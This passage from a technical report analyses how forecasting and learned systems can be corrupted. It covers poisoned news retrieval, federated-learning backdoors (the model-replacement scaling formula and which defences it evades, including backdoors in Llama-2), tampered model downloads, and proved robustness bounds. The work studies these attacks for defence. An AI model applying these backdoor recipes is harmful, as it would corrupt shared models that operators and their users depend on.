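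The combined defence also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It changed 29% of decisions, whereas rerunning the undefended system changed 9%. It discarded 39% of the genuine news passages it read and needed 48 model calls per forecast. The share of forecasts too weak to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy from either defence alone, but a loss would be hard to detect in stock forecasts that are right about half the time.

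Separating the evidence can also help. When Lu and Zhang had their basic forecaster make one forecast per article and take the median, its Brier score without an attack improved from 0.250 to 0.222. The method worked well against a single false article. But when about seven articles included five false ones arguing against the original forecast, 40% of the median forecasts still flipped.

### An honest majority and control of the index

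Partitioned retrieval assumes that most of the evidence behind a forecast is honest. Xiang and colleagues state that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person who had only those passages couldn't answer reliably. This condition must hold for each question. The cloud company's archive may contain millions of honest articles but only two about a small customer, so three false articles about that customer could outnumber them.

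Counting articles can also overstate the number of independent sources. Twenty websites may reprint the same press release, so their agreement isn't evidence that it is true. An operator could accept news only from approved publishers. This stopped Lu and Zhang's attack when the articles came from unknown publishers, but falsely labelling them with approved names restored the full effect, so the operator also needs to verify who published each article. Verification still wouldn't stop an attacker who pays an approved press-release service to distribute a false story.

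Partitioned retrieval also requires the operator to control the index, the searchable copy of the archive, to decide which passages each run may see. An operator with its own news archive can do this, but a system that searches the open web can't, and different searches may return the same article to every run. The commercial AIA and Grok systems rely on outside search services, so filtering is the only one of the two defences they can use.

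Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to an event that only one source reports, which would let a system act on the doubts that the AIA Forecaster's supervisor already records. This would also delay the response to genuine news that one outlet reports first, and nobody has yet measured how much that delay would reduce accuracy.

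## Corrupted model updates: shared training, downloaded weights and automatic releases

Someone who replaced a forecasting model could make it produce false forecasts even if the operator checked every article the model uses, and the change would take effect at once wherever the model runs. Updates can reach production through joint training with other organisations, downloads from public repositories, and the operator's own release software.

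### Averaging changes from many clients

Suppose 100 cloud companies want a shared model of how long workloads last, but they may not show each other their customers' records. In federated learning, each company (a client) trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change in the parameters to a central server, which averages the changes. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists real uses such as next-word prediction in Google's phone keyboard and credit ratings for small firms at WeBank.

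Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the averaging rule. In each round the server picks m of the n clients at random and sends them the current shared model G. Client i trains it into a local model L(i), and the server computes

new G = G + (η/n) × the sum of (L(i) − G) over the m chosen clients.

The number η is the server's learning rate. When η = n/m, the new shared model is the average of the local models. With a smaller η, the shared model changes less in each round.

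With n = 100 and η = 1, each client's change counts for one hundredth. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the forecast in days for one type of workload, which is currently 120. A dishonest client wants it to be 60. If the client submits a change of −60, the shared forecast falls only to 119.4, and the honest clients soon pull it back. So the client multiplies its change by 100 and submits −6,000, which averaging reduces to −60. Late in training, the honest changes are small and largely cancel out. If the other chosen clients' changes add up to 5 days, the new forecast is 60.05.

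To install any model X in this way, a client submits

L = G + (n/η) × (X − G).

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this attack "model replacement". A client that doesn't know n or η can raise the multiplier a little each round and test whether the shared model has changed as intended.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested an attack on an image classifier trained by 100 clients, ten of them active in each round. The attacker wanted the shared model to label cars with some unusual feature, such as green paint, as birds. After one malicious submission in one round, the model did so almost every time. The effect then faded gradually, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same. When attackers could take part repeatedly, submitting malicious models from 1% of the clients worked as well as poisoning only the training data of 20%.

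### Limits on what a client can change

The server can defend against malicious changes with norm clipping, which caps the size of each change at a maximum M. It divides each change by max(1, size/M), so larger changes shrink to size M and smaller ones stay the same. With M = 60, the malicious change of −6,000 shrinks to −60 and moves the shared forecast by only 0.6.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a statistic that a few extreme values can't move far. If five clients propose changes of −300, −2, −1, 0 and 1 days, the average is −60.4 but the median is −1. The trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is also −1. With many parameters, the server takes the median or trimmed mean of each separately. A third rule, Krum, compares whole changes and adopts the one closest to its neighbours.

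These rules fail when dishonest clients are in the majority. If three of the five clients agree to propose −60 and the others propose 0 and 1, the median is −60. Zhang, Liu and colleagues list the condition for each rule, from which the largest tolerable number of dishonest clients follows:

| Rule | Condition on f dishonest clients out of n | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
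| Median or trimmed mean | 2f + 1 < n | 1 | 4 | 49 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 0 | 3 | 48 |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by trimming) | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 0 | 1 | 24 |

These rules also assume that the clients hold similar amounts of similar data. A company whose customers run unusually long jobs will propose unusual changes, and a median discards them as it would an attack. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, advises that when clients' data differ strongly, the server may need a trusted signal, such as its own validation data. One such method, FLTrust, compares each client's change with one the server computes from a small clean dataset, so it doesn't need a majority of clients to be honest. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, object that giving the server clean data contradicts the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide.

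Protecting clients' privacy also interferes with the other defences. A client's change can reveal something about its training data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server then can't detect a malicious change or trace it to a client. It also can't take a median of the changes, because it can't see them individually.

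### Where attacks and defences stand

Dao and colleagues compared the main defences under the same conditions, with an attacker who controlled 10% of the clients. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. Each figure is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted, averaged over 30 rounds.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Norm clipping | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
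| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaled changes in a single round | 99.4% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary-sized changes over many rounds, fixed trigger | 58.2% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 82.6% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary-sized changes over many rounds, optimised trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clipping and trimming now stop the 2018 attack. Krum does badly against it because Krum favors changes that are close to others, and the scaled changes from several malicious clients are close to one another. Patient attackers are harder to stop because their changes look much like those of other clients. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice than slow attacks.

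The last row overstates the effect of the poisoning, because the attackers designed these triggers to exploit existing weaknesses in the shared model. Such triggers could fool it up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had trained. No way of combining updates can remove a weakness that the clean model already has.

Honest clients can take a long time to overwrite a backdoor. Under plain averaging, the backdoor with the fixed trigger worked more than half the time for 263 of the 300 rounds after the attack stopped. A higher server learning rate makes the backdoor fade sooner, but it also lets the attack take hold faster.

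For language models, *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for clients whose model changes are too similar. Honest clients train on different data, so their changes point in different directions, whereas malicious clients share a goal, which makes their changes more alike. The server links clients whose changes are nearly parallel, describes each client by its position in the resulting network, and discards those outside the largest cluster. In tests with ten clients, up to four of them malicious, one attack made Llama-2 respond negatively to a trigger 71% of the time when the server simply averaged the changes. The rate was 77% with FLAME and 66% with FreqFed, two earlier defences, and zero with FedGraph.

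The abstract reports attack success rates consistently below 10% under FedGraph, but the paper's detailed results include rates of 15% to 21% in several other tests. In the tests where the attacker wanted the model to give wrong labels, the rate was 29% to 50%, though the model gave those labels about as often without the trigger. The method also assumes that more than half of the clients are honest. Attackers might weaken its signal by giving each malicious client different data, since Dao and colleagues found that this makes those clients' updates diverge.

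FreqFed did much better in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), where both it and Krum kept the backdoor's success near zero as long as fewer than half of the ten clients had poisoned data. In that paper's main experiments, the clients held similar data and didn't amplify their changes. In the *FedGraph* tests, the data differed between clients, and the malicious ones scaled their changes up by a fifth. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

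All the clients in Zhao, Hu and Liu's experiments followed the rules. The false examples came from outside, as could happen if several companies downloaded the same contaminated public dataset. Once more than half of the clients held such examples, every defence the researchers tested failed. When the poisoned examples made up 10% of the data and were spread over all the clients, the backdoor worked 93% to 99.5% of the time without defences and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. An honest majority therefore has to mean a majority of clients with clean data, which a server can't establish by vetting its clients' intentions.

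A defence can also work outside the conditions of its proof. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) trained a predictor of engine failure with four clients. The backdoor it tested succeeded 94.9% of the time under averaging, 49.8% under the median and 6.4% under Krum. Krum's proof covers four clients only if all of them are honest, so it doesn't guarantee this experimental result.

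All of these defences run on the server, so they assume the server is honest. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) shows that a malicious server can reconstruct examples resembling clients' data from their updates, then use those examples to plant advertisements in a question-answering model. Clients can weaken this backdoor by training the finished model further on their own clean data.

### Downloaded weights and packages

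A company that doesn't train its own predictor can download one, but the publisher may have planted a backdoor in the weights. The software packages that prepare the model's input and convert its output matter as much as the weights. A package that divides every forecast by ten turns 300 days into 30 without changing the weights. Some weight formats can also contain code that runs when a machine loads the file, which could give an attacker control of the machine as well as the forecast.

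In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that ordinary practices such as sharing models and reusing open-source software let adversaries reach systems they could not break into. The memorandum's four main cases are a chatbot that users corrupted, manipulation of Wikipedia and an image dataset, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and a study of poisoned medical data. They show how false data spreads, but none involves tampering with published weights, so they provide little evidence of how often that happens.

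Operators can use hashes and signatures to check a downloaded file's origin and whether it has changed, but not how the model behaves. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice two different files never have the same one. If an operator records the hash of the file it tested, it can later confirm that the file in production is identical. A publisher's signature, like one on a log entry, shows that the file was signed with the publisher's secret key.

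| What the attacker does | Hash that the operator recorded after testing | Publisher's signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alters a file on a download site | Reveals the change | Reveals the change |
| Takes over the publisher's account and replaces both the file and the hash posted beside it | Reveals the change | Reveals the change, unless the account also gives access to the key |
| Steals the key and signs a new version | Doesn't help, because every new version has a new hash | Doesn't help |
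| Poisons the publisher's training data | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Alters the package that loads the weights | Helps only if the operator also recorded the package's hash | Helps only if the publisher signs the package too |

A hash posted on the same page as the file is weak evidence, since anyone who can replace one can probably replace the other. Pinning, which means refusing any file except the version the operator tested, is more useful. It stops silent replacement but also keeps out repairs, so the operator eventually has to accept a new version and needs evidence about how the publisher made it. Hershkovitz recommends that government agencies require records of origin and integrity controls while developers are creating datasets and models, instead of waiting until deployment.

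### A faulty file that spread across a network

Some operators update a predictor so often that nobody inspects each release. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites. It uses a model to give every request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or a program sent it, and customers use the score to block bots. A feature file lists the traits the model uses. Because bots change tactics quickly, Cloudflare's software rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in the network.

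On 18 November 2025 this process caused what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the feature file then began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, the most the machines had reserved memory for. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away genuine visitors. According to the monitoring company ThousandEyes, the outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services.

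Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute run could produce a good file or a bad one. At 14:24 they stopped the automatic releases, and by 14:30 they had sent out an earlier file that worked. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

Cloudflare states that no malicious activity caused the outage, but a malicious file would take the same path to the same machines. An attacker would want a less obvious fault. A file of 60 features that named the wrong measurements would fit within the memory limit, and the machines might go on producing plausible but wrong scores. The older software's zeros are closer to that kind of fault than the crashes are, because customers' rules treated the zeros as real predictions.

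Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users, and add more switches for turning features off across the network. Strict checks can reject a file that is too long or badly formed, but to catch the wrong measurements, they would also have to compare the model's scores before and after the change.

### Why an old record says little about a new version

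Suppose the cloud company's forecaster has been right in 980 of its last 1,000 forecasts. When the company installs a new version, it has no results yet for the new model. It can run the new model on the same 1,000 workloads, which should catch many accidental errors. But a backdoored copy of the old model would also score 980, because the old workloads don't contain the trigger.

The aircraft-engine paper warns that monitoring that relies on accuracy on clean data is "functionally blind" to such a backdoor. It recommends also testing with inputs that contain the trigger. An operator can test only the triggers it knows or can guess, so an attacker would choose a different one.

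A version change also affects the choice of trust parameter. At 98% accuracy, the formula from the previous section sets λ at 1/7, which gives a robustness bound of 8. If the company keeps that setting for the new version, it accepts a possible eightfold cost based on the old version's accuracy. It could instead start the new version at λ = 1, where the bound is 2 but the forecast has no effect, or at λ = 1/2, where the bound is 3 and correct forecasts still help. It could then lower λ as results come in. For 100-day workloads this takes months, and a backdoor might stay inactive throughout.

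### When a proved bound survives the change

According to Zhao and colleagues' survey of learning-augmented algorithms, a theorem still applies after a model is replaced only if it covers arbitrary predictions or the new model satisfies every assumption the theorem makes.

The skier's robustness bound holds for arbitrary predictions, even if the model changes during the season. Suppose the company asks for a new forecast every day and applies the purchase rule to the latest one, with B = 100 and λ = 1/2. Whatever the forecasts, it never buys before day 50 or rents beyond day 199. Buying on day t costs t − 1 + 100, while the best cost in hindsight is at least the smaller of t and 100. The ratio of the company's cost to the best cost is highest when t is 50 or 200, where it is just under 3. If the workload ends before the company buys, the ratio is below 2.

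The consistency bound of 1.5 is easier to violate. If the old model wrongly forecasts a short workload and a new model corrects the forecast on day 150, the company buys that day and pays 249. The best cost is 100, so the ratio is 2.49, even though the current forecast is right.

A corrupted model can make a learned database index miss records as well as slow it down. A lookup in the PGM-index relies on every stored line being accurate to within ε positions. If an attacker replaced the lines with less accurate ones, a lookup could search the wrong part of the array and miss a record that is in the database. Inserting poison keys can't cause this failure, because the builder fits new lines to whatever keys it receives.

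The skier's bound also depends on the update changing only the forecast. If the same release contains the purchase rule, an attacker can set λ to 1/1000 or remove the hedge, and the bound for the original rule no longer applies.

### Staged release

An operator can limit the reach of a bad version by releasing new models in stages. The operator might first run the new model in shadow mode, where it makes forecasts but the operator still acts on the old model's. The operator might then try a canary release, which gives the new model a small share of real decisions, and increase that share if nothing goes wrong.

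Shadow mode shows whether the new model is fast enough and how its forecasts differ from the old model's. Zhao and colleagues caution that it may not show the results of acting on the new forecasts, because the data can depend on the decisions made using the old ones. In a mobile network, for example, recorded traffic may never exceed the capacity reserved using the old model's forecasts. A new model that correctly forecasts higher demand would then look wrong.

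A canary release would probably have caught Cloudflare's bad file, since the machines that received it failed almost immediately. But each file would need its own trial, because the same program was producing good and bad files in turn. With a new file every five minutes, even an hour's trial would leave the network using features a dozen versions old, and bots could exploit the delay.

Backdoors are harder to catch this way. If a trigger occurs naturally in one workload out of 10,000 and the canary handles 1,000 workloads, the canary has about a 10% chance of encountering the trigger. If only the attacker can supply the trigger, they can wait to use it until the company has finished the release.

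### Decisions that rollback can't undo

Rollback replaces a bad version with an earlier one. Zhao and colleagues note that rollback must also deal with costs the system has already incurred and with stored data that the earlier version may need in a different form.

Suppose the company updates its forecasts daily, and a corrupted release predicts that every workload will be long. When it arrives, 200 workloads are between day 50 and day 99, and all of them will end before day 100. The old model correctly forecast that they would be short, so the company has been renting. Under the new forecasts they are already past the purchase day, so the company immediately buys for all 200 at a total cost of 20,000. Each purchase saves at most 50 days' rent, so the company loses at least 10,000. It loses this money even though every purchase is within the robustness bound, and rolling back the release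 three hours later doesn't recover it.

Workloads that haven't reached day 50 are unharmed, because the purchase rule makes the company wait until after the rollback. Hedging therefore limits the cost of a wrong forecast and also gives the operator time to notice a bad release. At λ = 1/10 the company waits only nine days, and a company that follows forecasts blindly buys on the first day.

The company could protect the older workloads by limiting its daily purchases. Postponing a justified purchase by one day costs one day's rent, whereas an unjustified purchase costs 100. In the example, a limit of ten purchases a day would have reduced the damage from 200 purchases to ten. The limit would also delay purchases when many workloads turn out to be long, which weakens the proved bound by the length of the delay.

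Changes that people make in response to a failure can outlast it too. After the Cloudflare outage, the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether they had a plan to reverse their emergency changes to network routing or whether the workarounds had become permanent. Restoring Cloudflare's feature file did not reverse the changes that customers had made to their own systems.

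Rollback also requires a version the operator knows is good. Cloudflare could identify one because the failure was obvious and recent. If a company discovers a backdoor in September, it may not know which of the year's releases introduced it. In federated learning, going back to an early model discards everything honest clients have contributed since.

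## What a robustness guarantee leaves to trust

Robustness is a strong general defense against all of these attacks. A robust algorithm's worst-case bound holds for any prediction, so it shouldn't matter whether an adversary corrupts the training data, a model update, the telemetry or a retrieved document. With λ = 1/2, the skier never pays more than three times the optimum, whoever influenced her forecast.

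The skier's bound holds even if an adversary controls the forecast, but its proof also assumes that she knows what day it is. Proofs for other algorithms assume that their random choices stay secret or that errors occur independently. An adversary may be able to break one of these assumptions instead.

### A day counter that runs slow

Suppose B = 100, λ = 1/2, and the skier's forecast correctly predicts a season of 1000 days. She should buy on day 50 and pay 149. But suppose she gets the day from a counter that advances only on days 1, 11, 21 and so on. The counter doesn't reach 50 until day 491. She buys then, after 490 days of rent, and pays 590. Her ratio is 5.9, although the bound is 3 and the forecast was right.

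This example is invented. A cloud company could make the same mistake if it relied on usage records to count the days a workload ran and nine out of ten records went missing.

An operator who noticed strange telemetry and raised λ as a precaution, to trust the forecast less, would lose more money than one who did nothing. At λ = 1 the skier ignores the forecast and buys when the counter shows 100, which happens on day 991. She pays 1090, a ratio of 10.9, although the rule's bound is 2.

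A weaker bound still holds if the counter's error has a known limit. If the counter makes the skier buy too early or too late by at most a factor of g, the same arithmetic as for the original rule gives a ratio of at most 1 + g/λ, which is 21 when g = 10 and λ = 1/2. The operator can't determine g from the counter's readings and so needs other evidence for it.

Some theorems allow for false observations within a stated limit. *Balanced Allocations with the Choice of Noise* (Los and Sauerwald, 2022) studies a load balancer that picks two servers at random and sends each job to the less busy one. With correct comparisons, the busiest of n servers ends up only about log₂ log n jobs above the average. The paper then lets an adversary decide the result of any comparison between servers whose loads differ by at most g jobs. If g is a constant, the gap still grows no faster than log log n. This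 bound doesn't cover an attacker who controls the load reports and can make a server with a long queue look idle.

An adversary can also send strange requests that the algorithm sees correctly. In *The Best of Many Worlds* (Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni, 2020), a system divides limited resources among T requests, for example by choosing which advertisement to show each visitor. If an adversary corrupts r of the requests, as in click fraud, the shortfall from the best allocation in hindsight grows like √T or r, whichever is larger. With a million requests, corrupting about a thousand doesn't change the order of the shortfall. Balseiro and colleagues prove that every algorithm's shortfall grows in proportion to the corruption. They also warn that methods that fix most of their decisions after the first few requests can perform badly if an adversary corrupts those early requests.

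The result is weaker when the system misjudges what a request is worth. Balseiro and colleagues note that these values often come from machine-learning models and show that the losses from inexact decisions add up. Over a million requests, an average loss of 0.01 per request comes to 10,000, which is ten times √T. Hebbar and colleagues' Steiner tree algorithm, which tolerates corrupted samples, similarly depends on accurate costs because it uses the cost it has incurred to decide how much of the sample to connect.

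### Random choices that an adversary can see

Many of the best bounds are for algorithms that make random choices, and these bounds depend on whether the adversary sees the results of earlier choices. The adversary always knows how the algorithm works, as Albers explains in *Online algorithms*. An oblivious adversary doesn't see the results of the random choices, so it has to fix the whole sequence of requests in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each request based on what the algorithm has done so far.

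The two kinds of adaptive adversary differ in how they produce the solution that the algorithm's is compared with. An online adversary has to serve each request as it goes along. An offline adversary, as *To buy or not to buy* (2025) explains, can wait until the sequence is complete and then serve it optimally.

*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) proves that randomness helps little against adaptive adversaries. *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2020) restates the central result for non-distributed algorithms. If a randomized algorithm has competitive ratio c against an adaptive offline adversary, some deterministic algorithm also has ratio c.

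Randomizing can hurt the skier if someone can see when she buys. With B = 100, λ = 1/2 and a long forecast, the randomized rule by Kumar and colleagues draws a purchase day between 1 and 50, and its expected ratio is at most 2.61. Suppose that someone sees her buy and can end the season that day. If she buys on day 10, she pays 109 when 10 would have been enough. Averaged over all draws, she pays about 127 and the optimum is about 28, a ratio of 4.6. The deterministic rule never buys before day 50 on a long forecast, so the same attack gives a ratio of only 2.98.

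A customer of the cloud company could do this by canceling on the day the company reserves a server for them, if they could tell when that happened, perhaps because their workload moved to another machine. The attack needs no access to the predictor. Generating better random numbers doesn't prevent it, because the customer reacts to the purchase and doesn't have to guess the draw.

### Errors that choose their moment

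Worst-case bounds are often too loose to be useful, so theorists also prove intermediate guarantees for predictors that are usually right. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) gives a general model for this. Each request arrives with a suggested answer. Independently for each request, the suggestion is a good one from a guide who knows all the requests with probability 1 − β. Otherwise, it comes from an adversary who also knows all the requests. Setting β = 0 gives consistency and β = 1 gives robustness.

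In earlier models of this type, such as the one in *Online Algorithms with Randomly Infused Advice* (2023), the bad suggestions are random. Dallot and colleagues' model is harsher because the bad suggestions can be as harmful as possible, but they still arrive at random times.

Their method can turn almost any algorithm that works without predictions into one that uses them. For each request, the new algorithm follows the suggestion with a fixed probability and otherwise does what the original would have done. In this report's convention, that probability is 1 − λ. When visitors must be matched to advertisers as the visitors arrive, the best algorithm without predictions achieves about 63% of the largest possible number of matches. At λ = 1/2, the new algorithm guarantees 79% of that maximum with good suggestions and 50% with bad ones.

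Dallot and colleagues also apply the method to caching. A cache holds k pages in fast memory. If someone requests a page that isn't there, the cache suffers a miss, fetches the page and has to evict another to make room. The goal is to have few misses, and the suggestion names a page to evict. The competitive ratio is at most the smallest of

2 / ((1 − λ)(1 − β)), 2H / (1 − (1 − λ)β) and k,

where H stands for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which is close to the natural logarithm of k. For a cache of 1000 pages, H is about 7.5. At λ = 1/2 the bounds are:

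| Chance that a suggestion is bad (β) | Bound on the competitive ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.02 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 29.9 |

The original algorithm, which uses no predictions, has a ratio of about 14. By this measure, the suggestions help until about 70% of them are bad.

An attacker can make this table misleading by corrupting only a few suggestions. The cache uses a suggestion only when it has to evict a page. Suppose 2% of requests cause a miss, and the attacker corrupts only the suggestions for those requests. An audit would find that 98% of suggestions were good, so the table would seem to guarantee a ratio of 4.1. But every suggestion the cache used was bad, so the only bound that applies is 29.9. The attacker has to know which requests will miss, which is easy for pages that nobody has requested before.

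Dallot and colleagues' bounds give some protection against attacks that come in long bursts, because they hold for every stretch of the sequence, measured against the best possible result from the cache's state at the start of that stretch. If an attacker corrupts all the suggestions in one stretch containing a tenth of the requests, the bound is 29.9 times the optimal number of misses there and 4 times elsewhere. The overall bound is about 6.6 if the optimal solution's misses are spread evenly, and about 24.8 if 80% of them fall within the attacked stretch. These figures leave out an allowance of 2k extra misses for each stretch, which is 2000 misses for a cache of 1000 pages, so the guarantee is weak against short attacks.

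The model also lets a separate monitor estimate β and adjust the level of trust as the predictor changes. It would react to a long burst, but only after some of the damage had been done. Dallot and colleagues list the independent coin tosses as a limitation of their model. They add that the model captures how often suggestions are bad but not how bad they are, which makes it a poor fit for one-off decisions such as ski rental.

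### Consulting several predictors

An operator who doubts one predictor can consult several and rely on whichever has done best. The standard method is called Hedge. After each decision, every predictor receives a loss between 0 and 1. Hedge gives each predictor a weight of e^(−η × its total loss so far), where η sets how quickly the weights react to losses. It then picks a predictor to follow at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

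The guarantee concerns regret, which is Hedge's expected total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, quotes an explicit bound for N predictors and T decisions:

regret ≤ √(2T ln N) + (ln N)/8.

With ten predictors and 10,000 decisions, Hedge's total loss exceeds the best predictor's by at most about 215. If the best predictor's total loss is 500, Hedge's is at most 715, even if an attacker controls the other nine and the operator doesn't know which one is sound.

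But the bound doesn't help if all ten predictors learned from the same poisoned records. If each loses 0.4 per decision, the best of them loses 4000 in total, and Hedge can lose up to 4215 and still satisfy its guarantee. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that low regret against a pool of non-robust predictors doesn't make the combination robust. The pool has to include a robust algorithm, and someone has to prove that combining it with the others preserves its bound.

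The guarantee also requires losses to lie between 0 and 1, so the operator divides every cost by the largest possible one. If most decisions cost a few dollars but one contract could cost $1000, the regret bound of 215 corresponds to $215,000. A compromised predictor that predicts well on the small decisions can do serious damage on a few large ones without violating the bound.

Hedge also relies on accurate reports of each predictor's loss. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary who can falsify the losses that the algorithm sees. The corruption level C is the sum, over all decisions, of the largest change to any predictor's loss. The paper shows that the true regret is at most the regret on the false losses plus 2C, because the adversary can make the algorithm's choices look better by up to C and the best predictor look worse by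 up to C. With ten predictors and 10,000 decisions, an adversary who can rewrite the losses for a tenth of the decisions has C = 1000, and the bound on regret rises from 215 to 2215.

No algorithm can avoid a loss of this order. Amir and colleagues give an example with two predictors, one always right and the other always wrong. For the first C decisions, the adversary makes both look perfect. The algorithm can't tell them apart, so its expected loss is at least C/2.

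Ito distinguishes between corrupting the predictions and corrupting the scores that record how well they did. When the uncorrupted losses are random and one of N predictors is better than the rest by an average of Δ per decision, false scores with total corruption C can cause a true regret of the order of (ln N)/Δ + C. If the predictions themselves are corrupted, Ito measures regret by the losses that result, and √(C(ln N)/Δ) replaces C. With N = 10, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1000, the corruption term is about 150 instead of 1000, ignoring constant factors.

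If an operator protects the predictors but takes their scores from open telemetry, an attacker can still corrupt the scores. Corrupted predictions are not necessarily less harmful overall than corrupted scores, because they may also make the best predictor worse, and regret doesn't include that loss.

### Guarantees in a pipeline

Companies usually run several algorithms together. One program may use a forecast to set how many servers to hold ready, while another assigns jobs to them and a scheduler on each server chooses what to run next. Zhao and colleagues explain why bounds for these parts don't automatically give a bound for the whole system, and state some conditions under which they do.

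In the simplest case, the system's cost is the sum of its parts' costs. If the system's optimal cost is at least a fraction s of the sum of the parts' optimal costs, then the system's ratio is at most the largest ratio of any part, divided by s. For example, suppose two teams each follow the ski-rental rule for their own server, with B = 100 and a robustness of 3, when one reserved server would have been enough for both. The optimal joint cost is 100, half the sum of their separate optimal costs, so the joint ratio is at most 6. With corrupted forecasts and long workloads, each team pays 299, for a total of 598, which is 5.98 times the optimal joint cost.

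Each part's guarantee must also hold for any input the earlier parts produce. That input may depend on the part's previous random choices, so the earlier parts can act as an adaptive adversary even if nobody intends any harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore require either fresh randomness, independent of everything that has happened so far, or a bound that holds against adaptive inputs.

When one component's output is the next one's input, a component can meet its guarantee while the whole system performs badly. Suppose ten one-hour jobs arrive for ten idle servers. If each server takes one job, they all finish after one hour, for a total completion time of 10. A corrupted load forecast instead makes the assignment program send all ten to one server, where a round-robin scheduler finishes them all at hour 10, for a total of 100. The scheduler is still within its guarantee of at most twice the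 optimum, because no schedule on that single server has a total below 55, but the total is ten times what the whole system could have achieved.

For this case, Zhao and colleagues' condition also needs a limit, for each link in the chain, on how much one part can raise the best cost available to the next. Here that limit is 5.5, so the bound for the system is 2 × 5.5 = 11. The operator has to work out the limit for the particular system, because the consistency and robustness of the parts don't determine it.

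Smoothness is even harder to carry over. To bound the error that reaches the next part, Zhao and colleagues need a limit on how much a small change in one output can alter the following input. A threshold has no such limit, since a one-day change in the forecast can move the skier's purchase from day 50 to day 200. Any program that plans around the purchase date then uses a date that is off by 150 days.

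### What robustness costs in a cache

In ski rental, a robust algorithm always does worse than the optimum when the forecast is right. In caching, this loss can be much smaller. No deterministic caching algorithm can have a ratio below k, but a randomized one can reach H, the sum from the caching bound above, against an oblivious adversary. Evicting the page whose next request is predicted to be furthest away matches the optimum if the predictions are correct, but the ratio has no upper limit if they are false.

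Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging*, present an algorithm called RPB-OM that matches the optimum when predictions are correct and has a robustness of H plus a constant. Their proof gives H + 2 at the smallest setting they test. They compare it with earlier methods:

| Algorithm | Consistency | Robustness | With k = 16 | With k = 1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
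| BlindOracle (follows predictions blindly) | 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| BlindOracle&LRU | 2 | 2k | 32 | 2000 |
| PredictiveMarker | 2 or more | 4H | 13.5 | 29.9 |
| LMarker | 2 or more | 2H + 4 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| RPB-OM | 1 | H + 2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

RPB-OM keeps track of every set of pages that a perfect cache might hold, given the requests so far. If a requested page is in none of these sets, even a perfect cache would miss. The algorithm then follows the prediction and resets a small budget, for example to 1. On each later miss that a perfect cache might have avoided, it uses one unit of the budget to follow the prediction again. When the budget runs out, it copies the choices of OnlineMin, an algorithm with ratio H that uses no predictions. It gains another unit if it goes so long without a miss that OnlineMin would have been expected to miss at least once.

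How much the algorithm trusts the predictions therefore depends on their recent results, but false predictions can never use up more than a small allowance between unavoidable misses. Chen and colleagues point out that reaching exactly H would mean always copying OnlineMin and ignoring the predictions.

In tests on a standard set of processor workloads with k = 16, robustness did not visibly worsen performance. With one simple predictor, RPB-OM had 1.25 times as many misses as the optimum, compared with 1.40 for both OnlineMin and blind trust. With a better predictor, the figures were 1.22 for RPB-OM and 1.26 for blind trust. These predictors made ordinary mistakes and were not under attack. An attacker could raise RPB-OM's misses more than fourfold without exceeding the bound of 5.4. The bound also counts all users' misses together, so one user could suffer most of them, as in the scheduler.

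The result also depends on keeping the cache's random choices hidden. If an attacker can see which pages are in the cache, the theorem about adaptive adversaries applies, and no algorithm can guarantee a ratio below k. For the 1000-page cache, the best possible guarantee worsens from a ratio below 10 to 1000. An attacker may be able to work out what the cache holds without access to its memory, because a page that loads slowly was probably not in the cache.

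### Separate clocks and separate predictors

Engineers know how to protect many of these inputs. The company could number and sign its usage records, so that missing ones leave a visible gap. It could also take the date from an authenticated time service. The skier would then know when day 50 had come and would pay 149, unless the authenticated clock was wrong.

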